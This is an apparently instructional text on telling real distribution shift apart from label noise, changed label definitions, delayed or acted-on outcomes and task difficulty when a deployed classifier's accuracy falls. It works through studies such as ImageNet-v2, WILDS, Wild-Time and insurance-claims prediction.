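So 500 cases per period are more than enough to detect the large rise but not quite enough to detect the small one. For the model in the example, the larger audit result would mean that noise explains 6.4 points of lost accuracy, plus or minus 2.3. Published audits can be less precise. When one annotator blindly relabelled a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Guo estimated that 10% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%.

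If only 3% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 500 will include about 15 frauds, too few to show how often frauds are mislabeled. For rare outcomes like this, the team can sample recorded frauds and recorded honest payments separately, then weight the results by each group's share of all payments.

Some organisations routinely collect two labels for each case, so they can use the agreement between them to estimate label noise without extra labelling. If two people each err independently with probability ρ, they agree with probability 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is 96% for a flip rate of 2% and 82% for a flip rate of 10%. But agreement can stay high while the labels get worse if people make the same mistakes, for example because new staff all receive the same bad instructions.

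### Estimating the best achievable error from disagreement

A team with many labels per case can estimate the best achievable error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) does this using each case's "soft label" c, the probability that the answer is "yes", and averaging the smaller of c and 1 − c over all cases. The method requires neither a model nor the inputs. If the soft labels are exact, 1,000 cases are enough to estimate this error to within about two percentage points with 95% probability.

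For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Ishida and colleagues estimated a best achievable error of 3.48%. A classifier scored on labels drawn at random from the same people's votes had an error of 3.85%, so its excess error was about 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had seemed to beat the theoretical minimum, but its error was no longer below the estimate when it was scored on labels drawn from the later, noisier votes.

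In practice, c is usually the share of a handful of people who said "yes", and this makes the estimate too low. If opinion on a case is evenly split, the case should contribute 0.5 to the average. But three voters can never split evenly, and they will sometimes be unanimous by chance. On average, the case contributes only 0.25 with three voters, 0.38 with ten and 0.44 with fifty. A team that moved from three voters to ten between periods would therefore see its estimate of the best achievable error rise even if nothing else had changed. Ishida and colleagues give a correction, but it requires knowing which answer is truly more likely for each case.

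They also estimated the lowest achievable error, over several years, in predicting which papers the machine-learning conference ICLR would accept. They averaged each paper's review scores, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities. The estimated error was 6.8% (± 1.0) in 2017, 9.6% (± 0.5) in 2022 and 8.0% (± 0.4) in 2023. Someone using the best possible rule each year to predict decisions from these scores would have lost nearly three points of accuracy between 2017 and 2022.

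That conclusion depends on the converted scores being the true chances of acceptance. It also doesn't show whether the committees became less consistent or more papers fell near the borderline, since either would raise the estimate. The method suits only tasks in which people can judge the answer from the case in front of them, such as identifying what a photograph shows. It doesn't suit predicting whether a borrower will default next year, for example, because the panel's votes would only be forecasts.

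### When the label changes meaning

Unlike random errors, a changed definition gives a new model something useful to learn. Ji and colleagues found an example in American health insurance claims. One outcome they predicted was a low estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched from the MDRD formula for calculating eGFR to a newer one called CKD-EPI. The claims data had separate codes for the two, so a low result under one code did not count as a low result under the other.

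A model trained in 2017 to predict low MDRD results could correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018 and still be marked wrong, because the laboratory had recorded the result under CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results had learned only from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many of the low results that other laboratories recorded in 2018. Four of the six eGFR outcomes in the data showed temporal shift.

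Ji and colleagues then merged the six codes into one outcome. Its frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and a model trained on 2017 data and one trained on 2018 data both reached an AUC of around 0.91 on the 2018 data. The patients' outcomes had not become harder to predict, and the link between their histories and their kidney function had not changed enough to matter. Retraining on the separate codes would also have recovered the lost performance, but it would have taught the model which laboratories used which formula.

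A relabelling audit can reveal a changed definition if the auditors work from written definitions. They label cases from both periods twice, once under the old definition and once under the new. If the old definition reproduces the earlier recorded labels and the new one reproduces the later ones, the labels have changed meaning and are not necessarily noisier. Other signs of a changed definition are disagreements with the recorded labels that begin on a particular date, all run in one direction or come from a few offices. If the old records contain enough detail, a team can relabel them under the new definition and compare the two periods using the same definition.

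### Late outcomes and outcomes that people changed

A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until weeks later, and the records show it as legitimate until someone reports it. The newest labels are therefore incomplete and the newest scores are wrong, though later reports will partly correct both. Ji and colleagues mention such delays as one reason shift is harder to detect as predictions are made than in old data.

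Labels can also be complete and correct but affected by people acting on the predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and nurses phone them and prevent some of the readmissions. Each readmission the nurses prevent is then recorded as a false alarm by the model.

The detector from the previous section shows the size of both effects. In the "late" column, 30% of positives are still unreported, whether or not the detector flagged them. In the "acted on" column, staff prevent the outcome in half of the positive cases the detector flagged.

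| | Complete outcomes | Late | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The detector is equally good in all three columns, but the false positive rate rises in the last two. A team that checked only for a pure base-rate change would therefore rule that change out and might blame the model.

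Late reports can also make a model look better than it is. If investigators confirm flagged frauds within days, but missed frauds are recorded only after customers complain, most of the frauds not yet recorded are ones the model missed. Suppose a model catches 80% of frauds, and the records contain all of the frauds it caught but only half of those it missed. Its measured true positive rate is then 0.89, and it will fall to 0.80 as the remaining complaints arrive.

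To correct for late labels, a team can compare labels of the same age. It might score every month's payments using only the reports received within 90 days of each payment, and leave out payments that are not yet 90 days old. It can also rescore one past month using the labels available after 30, 60 and 90 days. If the score changes a lot between those dates, recent scores are not comparable with old ones. This works as long as the speed at which customers report doesn't change.

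When people have acted on a model's predictions, waiting does not help, and relabelling would find no errors because the patients really did stay out of hospital. Retraining can do harm. In the table, 32% of flagged patients are readmitted, but 64% would have been if nobody had called them. A model retrained on these records would predict the lower figure. If the hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, it would then stop flagging and calling these patients, and more of them would be readmitted.

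The cleanest check is to take no action on a small random share of flagged cases and score the model on those. A bank can let a few suspicious payments through at a known cost, but a hospital may be unable to justify withholding a useful call from a nurse. The hospital can at least record which patients nurses called. Comparing those patients with the ones who weren't called gives weaker evidence, because nurses probably call the sickest first.

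### The ImageNet-v2 dispute

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues published ImageNet-v2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. Researchers then argued over how much of the drop was a failure of the models and how much came from the way the images were chosen.

Both sets relied on annotators who judged whether each candidate image showed a given class. The share who say yes is the image's selection frequency, and images with a low selection frequency tend to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Recht's group chose new images whose measured frequencies matched those of the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that about ten annotators per image give only a rough estimate of its true selection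 frequency. Most candidates from the photo site Flickr had lower true frequencies than ImageNet's images, so a candidate's high measured frequency was often due to chance.

Engstrom and colleagues showed in a simple mathematical model of the process that the new set becomes a mixture of the intended images and unfiltered candidates. With ten annotators and their illustrative settings, unfiltered candidates would make up 29% of the new set. They then remeasured the frequencies with 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht's group had found a slightly higher average for the new ones.

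Reweighting the new images to match the originals on these fresh readings cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 annotators cut it further, to 3.6 (± 1.5). By this estimate, 8.1 points of the gap came from how the images were selected, but the exact split depends on the statistical method, and a second correction left a gap of 4.6 points. The label-flip formula does not apply here because the noise was in the readings used to choose images. That noise shifted the inputs towards images that annotators found less clear.

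*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested people on both ImageNet and ImageNet-v2. Five trained labellers classified 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together, and any valid label counted as correct. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point, while the models lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-v2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites this result as evidence that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap.

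The two findings are compatible. Engstrom's group identified which images had become more common, and Shankar's group showed that careful people could still classify them. If both are right, the best achievable error had hardly risen, and most of the models' drop in performance was excess error. The margin on each person's difference is about two points, so the test could have missed a small rise in difficulty, but not one of 5 to 8 points. The five people tested were the researchers themselves, and three of them had reviewed labels for these images a year earlier. The other two, who had not seen the images before, did equally well on both sets.

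In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop to images that show several objects. When they accepted any valid label, the gap for 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and it was below one point for 78 of the models. But different teams had relabelled the original and new images. By their labels, 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones have more than one valid answer, whereas Shankar's group, judging samples from both sets, had found 30.0% and 34.4%. Much of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from how the two teams labelled them, and a team that accepted more labels per image would make the new images look easier. The 5 to 8 points that remained when one team labelled both sets are a safer estimate of the gap.

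## The WILDS argument: compare models on the same later data

If neither the base rate nor the labels explain the fall, the next step is to test the deployed model and a later-period reference model on the same later cases. The best-known argument for this comparison is in section 5 of the WILDS paper. Koh and colleagues wanted their benchmark to contain only datasets where a distribution shift makes models substantially worse, so they had to work out how much of each fall in performance the shift caused.

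Most of the shifts in WILDS are between places, hospitals or users, and the main example of a shift over time is the satellite images of land use. The same argument applies to both kinds of shift. In monitoring, the earlier data are the deployed model's training data, and the later data are the new cases.

### Scoring one model twice

People usually measure a decline by training a model on some of the earlier data, then comparing its accuracy on the rest of that data with its accuracy on later data. The two scores can differ because the model has learned from data like the earlier cases but not from data like the later ones, and also because the later cases may be harder or easier for any model.

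Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from European photographs to find wheat heads, the grain-bearing tops of the plants, and then has to find them in North American fields. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the American fields were denser, the model would do worse there than in Europe, but the density would also lower the score of a model trained on American photographs. The gap between the first model's European and American scores would therefore overstate the harm done by the shift.

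Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of a model trained on period i and tested on period j, with 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

A(1, 1) − A(1, 2) = [A(1, 1) − A(2, 2)] + [A(2, 2) − A(1, 2)]

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, measured by how well this kind of model does when its training and test cases come from the same period. The second is the effect of the shift, which is the accuracy the deployed model loses because it was trained on earlier data. Both scores in the second bracket come from the same later cases, so neither model is tested on easier cases. The second bracket is zero in world N from the first section and ten points in world S.

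The cancellation is not perfect, because random label errors in the later cases still shrink the gap between the two models.

### Five in-distribution settings

A model's "in-distribution" performance is its score on cases from the same distribution as its training data. To measure how much a shift lowers performance, a researcher has to choose which in-distribution score to compare the old model with, and Koh and colleagues describe five options.

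| Setting | Training data | Test data | WILDS datasets that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Later | Later | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Earlier and later | Later | Wheat, land use, poverty maps, images of treated cells |
| Train-to-train | Earlier | Earlier | Camera-trap animals, tumours, code completion |
| Average | All groups | All groups, compared with one of the worst | Toxic comments, Amazon reviewers |
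| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | Molecules |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison because the reference model learns only from later data and is tested on the same data as the old model. But for the comparison to be fair, the reference model needs about as many training cases as the old model had, and there must be enough other later cases for testing. In WILDS, the original training sets hold most of the data, so there were never enough later cases, and Koh and colleagues did not use test-to-test for any of the ten datasets. A monitoring team usually has the same problem because it has years of old data and only a few months of new data.

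If the reference model is trained on too little data, the comparison underestimates how much the shift lowers accuracy. Suppose a deployed model trained on 100,000 earlier cases gets 80% of the later cases right, and a reference model trained on 5,000 later cases also gets 80%. The shift seems to have had no effect. The team can check this by training a third model on 5,000 of the earlier cases. If that model gets only 76% of the later cases right, the shift lowers accuracy by four points when both models have the same amount of training data. The loss of accuracy at 100,000 cases could be different, but it is unlikely to be zero.

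Mixed-to-test needs less later data. Koh and colleagues replaced some of the earlier training cases with later ones, keeping the training set about the same size, and tested on the remaining later cases. The reference model has to fit both periods at once, which may make it worse on the later one, so this setting can also understate how much the shift lowers performance. In the example by Hinder and colleagues in the first section, a straight line can separate the classes perfectly in either period, but no single line can do so in both. A straight-line classifier trained on the mixture would perform poorly, so the comparison would understate the loss caused by the shift.

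Mixed-to-test also tests whether one model can fit both periods at once. If no model of a given kind can, Koh and colleagues regard the shift as intractable for models of that kind. The setup is close to what many teams would do in practice, since they rarely throw away all their old data when they retrain.

The usual comparison, train-to-train, compares the old model's score on later data with its score on set-aside earlier data. It needs no later training data, but it doesn't control for differences in difficulty between the two sets. Koh and colleagues accept it when the old and new groups are numerous and divided at random. For example, their code-completion dataset has 8,421 software repositories, and they assigned most of them at random, so there is little reason to expect the new repositories to be harder as a whole. This reasoning doesn't apply to a comparison over time, because months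 aren't randomly assigned to "before" and "after", and a monitoring team usually has only a few later months.

The average setting compares a model's accuracy on everyone with its accuracy on one of the worst groups. It is practical when the groups are too small to train on separately, but small or hard groups can produce a large gap without any shift. Koh and colleagues found this with reviewers on Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses. Their model was 71.5% accurate overall and 56.0% accurate for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance would still have put the tenth percentile at 60.1%, because each person had only 25 reviews. Chance accounts for about 11 points of the 15.5-point gap.

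In a random split, the researcher shuffles all the data and divides it again into training and test sets. The test set then contains both earlier and later cases, so it may be easier or harder than the later cases alone. Koh and colleagues used a random split for molecules, and average precision was 34.4 after shuffling and 27.2 when the test molecules had unfamiliar structures. Each of the unfamiliar test molecules had a structure that occurred only once, so there were no other molecules with the same structure to put into training.

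WILDS also tuned each model's settings, such as its learning rate, for performance on shifted data and then used the same settings for the reference model. This made all of the measured gaps slightly too small.

### Satellite images from later years

The land-use dataset is the closest of the ten to ordinary monitoring. A model classifies each satellite image into one of 62 categories, such as shopping mall or road bridge. Koh and colleagues trained the old model on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 and tested it on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They trained the reference model on the same number of images as the old model, half from the earlier period and half from 2013 to 2018.

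| | Old model, earlier images | Old model, later images | Reference model, later images | Fall | Part recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Last year only (2017) | 59.7% | 48.1% | 54.3% | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | 48.6% | 26.0 | 16.3 |

By this measure, the shift accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall and a little over half of the fall for 2017. The true shares are probably larger, because only half of the reference model's training images were from 2013 or after, and some of those were from before the test period. The reference model was also less accurate on the later images (57.4%) than on the earlier ones (59.0%), so the later images seem to have been slightly harder, at least for this kind of model.

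The figures for the worst region are harder to interpret because the worst region changed. On the earlier images, the old model did better in Africa (69.1%) than in Europe (58.4%). On the later images, its accuracy fell nearly 37 points in Africa, to 32.3%, and about three points in Europe. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may have changed more over the period. They also considered whether a new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014 caused the decline, but accuracy fell gradually, without a sharp change when the sensor arrived.

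### Wheat fields with similar scores and different causes

For the wheat images, Koh and colleagues ran both the usual comparison and the controlled one. They measured accuracy as the number of correctly located wheat heads divided by the sum of that number, the missed heads and the false detections, averaged over images and then over photography sessions. The old model scored 77.1% on new images from European fields and 49.6% on images from North America and Australia, a fall of 27.5 points. A model trained on a mixture of old and new fields scored 63.3% on the same North American and Australian images. By the controlled comparison, the shift accounts for 13.7 points, about half of the fall.

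Koh and colleagues conclude that lower scores on the new data in WILDS are not due to those data being intrinsically harder. The wheat results support this less well than the land-use results, since the reference model still scored almost 14 points below the old model's European score. The new fields may be harder, or the reference model may have been trained on too few of them. Only about a quarter of its training images came from the new fields, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

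Planting density, at least, is unlikely to have made the test images harder. Based on the counts that Koh and colleagues published, the training images contain about 45 wheat heads each and the test images about 47. They used density to illustrate the argument and did not find that it caused the fall.

The results for individual sessions show how much the causes can vary within one dataset.

| Session | Old model | Reference model | Difference |
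|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Ciudad Obregón, Mexico (third session) | 63.3% | 65.6% | 2.3 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (first session) | 53.2% | 73.5% | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |

New training data helped about as much in Kansas as in Arizona, though someone who saw only the old model's scores would probably give priority to Arizona, where it scored 61 points below its European average. With the new data, the score in Kansas rose almost to the European level, while in Arizona the reference model was still wrong more often than right. Koh and colleagues attribute the difficulty in Arizona to strong contrast in the photographs and to wheat heads hidden under leaves. A different camera angle might reveal the hidden wheat heads, which retraining can't do. In Mexico, the difference of 2.3 points is no larger than the variation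 between training runs, so the old model's lower score there gives little reason to retrain.

These comparisons may also make retraining look better than it would be in practice. Koh and colleagues randomly split the photographs from each session between training and test sets, so the reference model was trained on photographs of the same field as the test photographs, taken with the same camera at about the same time. A farmer who retrained a model this year would use it on next year's fields. A monitoring team can reduce the problem by putting all the records from one customer, hospital or field in either the training set or the test set.

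### Scores that rise despite a shift

Some datasets that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS are just as useful for monitoring. They trained the language model BERT to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using a million reviews from 2000 to 2013. It was 75.0% accurate on its training reviews and 76.0% accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018. A similar model for Yelp reviews was 71.4% accurate on its training reviews and 76.0% accurate on later ones. Models usually do better on their training data than on new data, so the rise in accuracy between unseen reviews from the earlier and later periods was probably larger than these figures show.

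A team that monitored only accuracy would see no problem. Yet when Koh and colleagues trained other models on reviews from the later years, a test-to-test comparison, those models usually did better:

| Year | Amazon: old model | Amazon: later model | Yelp: old model | Yelp: later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.4% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| 2015 | 75.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 2016 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
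| 2017 | 76.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| 2018 | 76.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| 2019 | – | – | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The largest loss on Amazon was 1.1 points, in 2017. The largest on Yelp was 2.9 points, in 2018, although the paper's text gives it as 3.1.

The two brackets in the formula now have opposite signs. Averaged over the later years, the new models were 76.9% accurate on Amazon and 77.4% on Yelp. For models of this kind, the reviews had become easier by about 1.9 points on Amazon and 6.0 on Yelp, while the shift lowered the old models' accuracy by about 0.9 and 1.4 points. The first effect was larger, so the old models' accuracy rose. A growing share of one-star and five-star reviews could have made the reviews easier, since outright praise or complaint is easier to recognise than a three-star opinion.

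Yelp's results are also consistent with a shift that grows over time. In 2014 and 2015, just after the old model's training data ended, the later model had no advantage. From 2016 on, it was ahead by 1.8 to 2.9 points. However, the later model was trained on reviews from all the years from 2014 to 2019, so nobody could have had it in 2016. The table therefore shows how well a model could fit the whole later period.

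The Amazon differences are small enough that chance could account for part of them. There were about 4,000 test reviews per year. If one model was right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point for a single year and 0.2 points for all five years together. The loss of 1.1 points in 2017 would then be only about two standard errors from zero, but the five-year average of 0.9 would be about four. Even a real loss of one point may not justify the cost of retraining.

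Koh and colleagues found a more striking case when they compared product categories. They trained a model on Amazon reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It was 75.4% accurate on those categories and 75.2% accurate on clothing, shoes and jewellery, which it had never seen, so the usual comparison shows almost no gap. But a model trained on clothing reviews was 83.0% accurate on the same test, so the first model lost nearly eight points because the category was unfamiliar. On pet supplies, the first model was 76.8% accurate, which was higher than on its own categories but still two points below a model trained on pet supplies. Some categories had far fewer than a million reviews to train on, so Koh and colleagues caution that the small gaps they found elsewhere don't rule out a larger loss.

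Koh and colleagues were less careful with a dataset of photographs taken from cars, in which a model has to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and pedestrians, are present. The model was 87.1% accurate on a mixture of daytime and other images and 89.7% accurate on images taken outside daytime. They report no substantial drop, but this was a train-to-train comparison, which scores the same model on two different sets of images. By their own argument, the images taken outside daytime may be easier, and the higher score could hide a loss. A large loss is unlikely because about half of the training images were also taken outside daytime, but measuring any loss would require testing a reference model on the same images.

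### Stop-and-frisk and the inference to noise

The comparison can also suggest that retraining won't help. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary of WILDS, the team left out some datasets because performance differences came from factors other than distribution shift. One of these datasets records stops by the New York police under the stop-and-frisk policy, and the task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy, citing overwhelming evidence that it was racially discriminatory, and used the data to illustrate what happens in real policing.

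WILDS trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on police stops from 2009 and 2010 to predict who had a weapon, and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012. The model's inputs were 29 facts an officer could observe before the stop, plus the police precinct for the comparison by race. WILDS set one citywide threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, then calculated precision, the share of flagged people who had weapons, for each group. To test whether the model did badly for some groups because it had also learned from other groups, WILDS trained new models on those groups alone, with the same number of stops.

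| Group tested | Stops used for training | Precision, trained on all groups | Precision, trained on this group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pedestrians | 155,929 | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| Bronx | 69,129 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

The model trained on all groups had a precision of 0.362 for white pedestrians, so the differences between groups were large. Training on a single group did not reduce them. Koh and colleagues infer that the data are intrinsically noisier for some groups, and suggest that better predictions might require more information about each stop.

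The first half of this reasoning is sound, though the test for Black pedestrians was weak. They made up about 64% of the training stops, so the model trained on all groups had learned mostly from them. Stops in the Bronx made up only about 29%, so that comparison is more informative, and it also showed no benefit from training on the group alone. For this kind of model and these inputs, learning from other groups was not the reason precision was low.

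The inference from there to "noisier" is weaker, because precision also depends on the base rate. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were five times less likely to have one than white people. If the true and false positive rates were the same for both groups, a fivefold difference in the overall odds of having a weapon would reduce a precision of 0.362 to about 0.10. The observed precision for Black pedestrians was 0.135, so the difference in base rates could account for the whole disparity.

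Black pedestrians might even be the easier group to predict, as measured by best achievable error. Always predicting "no weapon" is wrong only as often as people have weapons, so the upper limit on the best achievable error for Black pedestrians is about a fifth of that for white pedestrians. The low precision has more to do with whom the police stopped. *Precinct or prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) estimated the chance of finding a weapon before each stop and found it to be very low in more than 40% of cases.

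A shared threshold causes another problem, which also affects tests for discrimination that compare how often police searches succeed. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) calls it the most notable limitation of such tests. Suppose a model knows everyone's risk exactly and flags people whose risk is at least 10%. In one group, every flagged person has a risk of 12%. In another, half of them have a risk of 12% and half 40%. Precision is 0.12 in the first group and 0.26 in the second, although the model is equally accurate for both. Precision depends on how far above the threshold the flagged people's risks are, and this can differ between groups whether or not one has noisier data.

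The shared threshold also complicates the comparison between the two models because it depends on how each model scores everyone in the city. A model trained only in the Bronx may therefore flag a different share of the people with weapons there than the citywide model does. Comparing the models' AUC within the Bronx would avoid this problem, as would comparing their precision with the threshold set to catch 60% of weapons in the Bronx alone.

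The experiment also doesn't control for time. Koh and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a test-to-test comparison for each group, but both models were trained on data from 2009 and 2010 and tested on data from 2011 and 2012. If police practice in the Bronx changed in 2011, both models would be out of date in the same way and would get similar scores. A model trained on some Bronx stops from 2011 and 2012 and tested on others from those years might have done better. The published results therefore can't rule out a loss from changes over time that training on later data would recover. An analyst with a similar result should train the reference model on data from the later period as well as from the right group, and compare the groups' base rates before calling one of them noisy.

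### Proteins that bind in different places

Koh and colleagues also left out a genetics dataset from the ENCODE project, partly because difficulty varied so much within it. The task is to predict where certain proteins that switch genes on and off attach to the genome. They attach in different places in different types of cell, although the DNA is the same. The model receives the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible each stretch of DNA is in the given cell type. The table gives the model's score out of 100 as average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve.

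For two proteins, MAX and JUND, Koh and colleagues trained models on several cell types and tested them on a new type. They also trained and tested models on the new type alone, using different chromosomes for training and testing.

| Protein and new cell type | Old model, familiar types | Old model, new type | Model trained on new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, GM12878 | 69.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| MAX, liver | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 |
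| JUND, HepG2 | 62.3 | 30.5 | 72.1 |
| JUND, K562 | 33.3 | 51.2 | 76.0 |

The usual comparison gives falls of about 23 points in both of the first two rows. Training on the new cell type recovered 12.6 points for liver but only 2.9 for GM12878. In the third row, the shift lowered the score by nearly ten points more than the fall, because HepG2 cells were easier to predict than the familiar types. In the last row, the old model's score rose by 18 points even though the shift lowered it by about 25, but its scores on the familiar types varied a lot between training runs.

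"Difficulty" here has more than one source. The protein MAX attaches to only 0.19% of the tested positions in GM12878 cells, compared with 0.42% or more in the other cell types tested for it. Average precision falls with the base rate, so part of the low score for GM12878 may come from the metric. The base rate doesn't explain the low score for liver, where it is 0.49%. The liver data came from a human donor, whereas the other types are cell lines grown in laboratories, and Koh and colleagues describe the liver data as lower in quality and noisier. The models trained on a single cell type also had several times less data than the old models, so the recovered part may be underestimated in every row.

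The JUND results show how much the estimated effect of a shift can depend on the choice of reference model. On average, models trained and tested on a single cell type scored 62.4, while models trained and tested on a mixture of types scored 54.1. For MAX, the two averages were nearly equal. The JUND models apparently could not fit several cell types at once, so a mixed-to-test comparison would have used a weak reference model and understated the effect of the shift.

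Koh and colleagues could not tell whether the network was too limited or the inputs lacked necessary information. The competition that supplied the data also provided measurements of gene activity and DNA shape, but none of the top entrants found them useful. If the network was too limited, a more flexible one might fit all the cell types, and some of the lost performance counted as difficulty in these comparisons would be recoverable.

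## Repeating the comparison across many time periods

Comparing an old model with a reference model from a later period covers only one pair of periods. A team with several years of records can train one model per period, then test each model on its own period and every later one. The scores, for example accuracies in percent, form a triangular matrix A(t, τ), where t is the training period and τ is the test period. Ten periods require ten models and give 55 scores.

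| Trained in | Tested in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 88 | 79 | 80 |
| Year 2 | – | 89 | 80 | 82 |
| Year 3 | – | – | 81 | 84 |
| Year 4 | – | – | – | 88 |

Retraining appears to help more in year 4 than in year 3, but a team that monitors only its first model would miss this. It sees only the top row, where accuracy drops by nine points in year 3 and then recovers slightly, so year 3 looks like the time to retrain. All the scores in a column come from the same test cases, so the difficulty of those cases can't explain the differences between models. In year 3, a new model reaches only 81%, two points above the old one. In year 4, a new model reaches 88%, eight points above the old one.

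The diagonal, where the training and test periods are the same, shows how hard each year is for this kind of model. Its scores must come from cases set aside before training. A column can also help show when a change happened. In the column for year 4, accuracy rises by two points with each newer model up to year 3, then by four points from the year 3 model to the year 4 model, so the largest change probably came between those years.

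### Wild-Time's gaps

Most published results on shift over time follow a row of the matrix instead. In *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of gradual changes, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the years before a cut-off, then compared each model's score on set-aside cases from those years with its score on later years. As a control, they ran a mixed-to-test comparison, with another model trained on all the years. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where it gives AUC times 100. Differences are calculated before rounding.

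| Task | Old model, earlier cases | Old model, later cases | Mixed model, later cases | Fall | Part recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of person in yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 | 18.5 | 15.1 |
| Land use in satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 | 11.7 | −4.2 |
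| Topic of news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Field of research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty did not cause the falls in performance. The control supports this for five of the tasks, where the mixed model recovered 79% or more of the loss, but not for readmission. On that task, the mixed model did about four points worse than the old one, though the two may be equally good because the old model's score varied by about 3.5 points between training runs. The results don't show that newer data would have recovered any of the 11.7 points lost on readmission. The share of patients readmitted also changed over the years, so the base rate is the first thing to check.

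Memorised answers could have raised the mixed model's scores in this control, because the later test set contains every later case and Yao and colleagues do not say whether they removed the ones the model had trained on. For the research papers, at least, the effect must have been small, because a training run of the stated length would have covered only about a fifth of the titles.

The gaps are also larger than a typical cut-off would give, because Yao and colleagues tried cut-offs that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the earlier part and kept the one with the largest gap. This favours cut-offs followed by unusually hard years as well as those followed by real shifts.

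### 1,010 tests on insurance claims

Ji and colleagues ran the column comparison on a much larger scale, using the insurance claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes: 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. For each outcome and year, they trained a logistic regression on over 15,000 facts, mostly from the previous 30 days, to predict whether the outcome would occur in the next three months. They then compared the models from adjacent years on the later year's data. There were five pairs of years for laboratory results and procedures and three for diagnoses, for a total of 1,010 tasks.

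With so many comparisons, some new models will look better by luck. Testing both models on the same cases reduces this problem. Suppose an old model is right on 80% of 2,000 cases and a new one on 82%. If these scores came from two separate samples of that size, the difference would be only 1.6 standard errors. When the cases are shared, those that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If the new model alone is right on 120 cases and the old one alone on 80, the standard error is √200/2,000, or 0.7 points, and the difference is 2.8 standard errors. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers, uses this idea.

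AUC depends on pairs of cases, so it needs a different test. Ji and colleagues used a permutation test:

1. They ranked all the cases by the old model's predictions and again by the new model's.
2. For each patient, they swapped the two models' ranks with probability one half, then recalculated the difference in AUC.
3. They did this 2,000 times and counted how often the shuffled difference was larger than the real one. If that happened m times, the p-value was (1 + m)/2,001.

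If the two models are equally good, swapping their ranks should make no systematic difference. All of a patient's records had to be swapped together, because the average patient contributed 34 monthly records that resembled one another. Treating these as independent would have made small differences look too certain.

Ji and colleagues ran this test only on tasks where the new model was clearly better on separate validation data. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from n tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/n, and counts the k results with the smallest p-values as discoveries. Finally, they kept only tasks where the new model's AUC was more than 0.01 higher.

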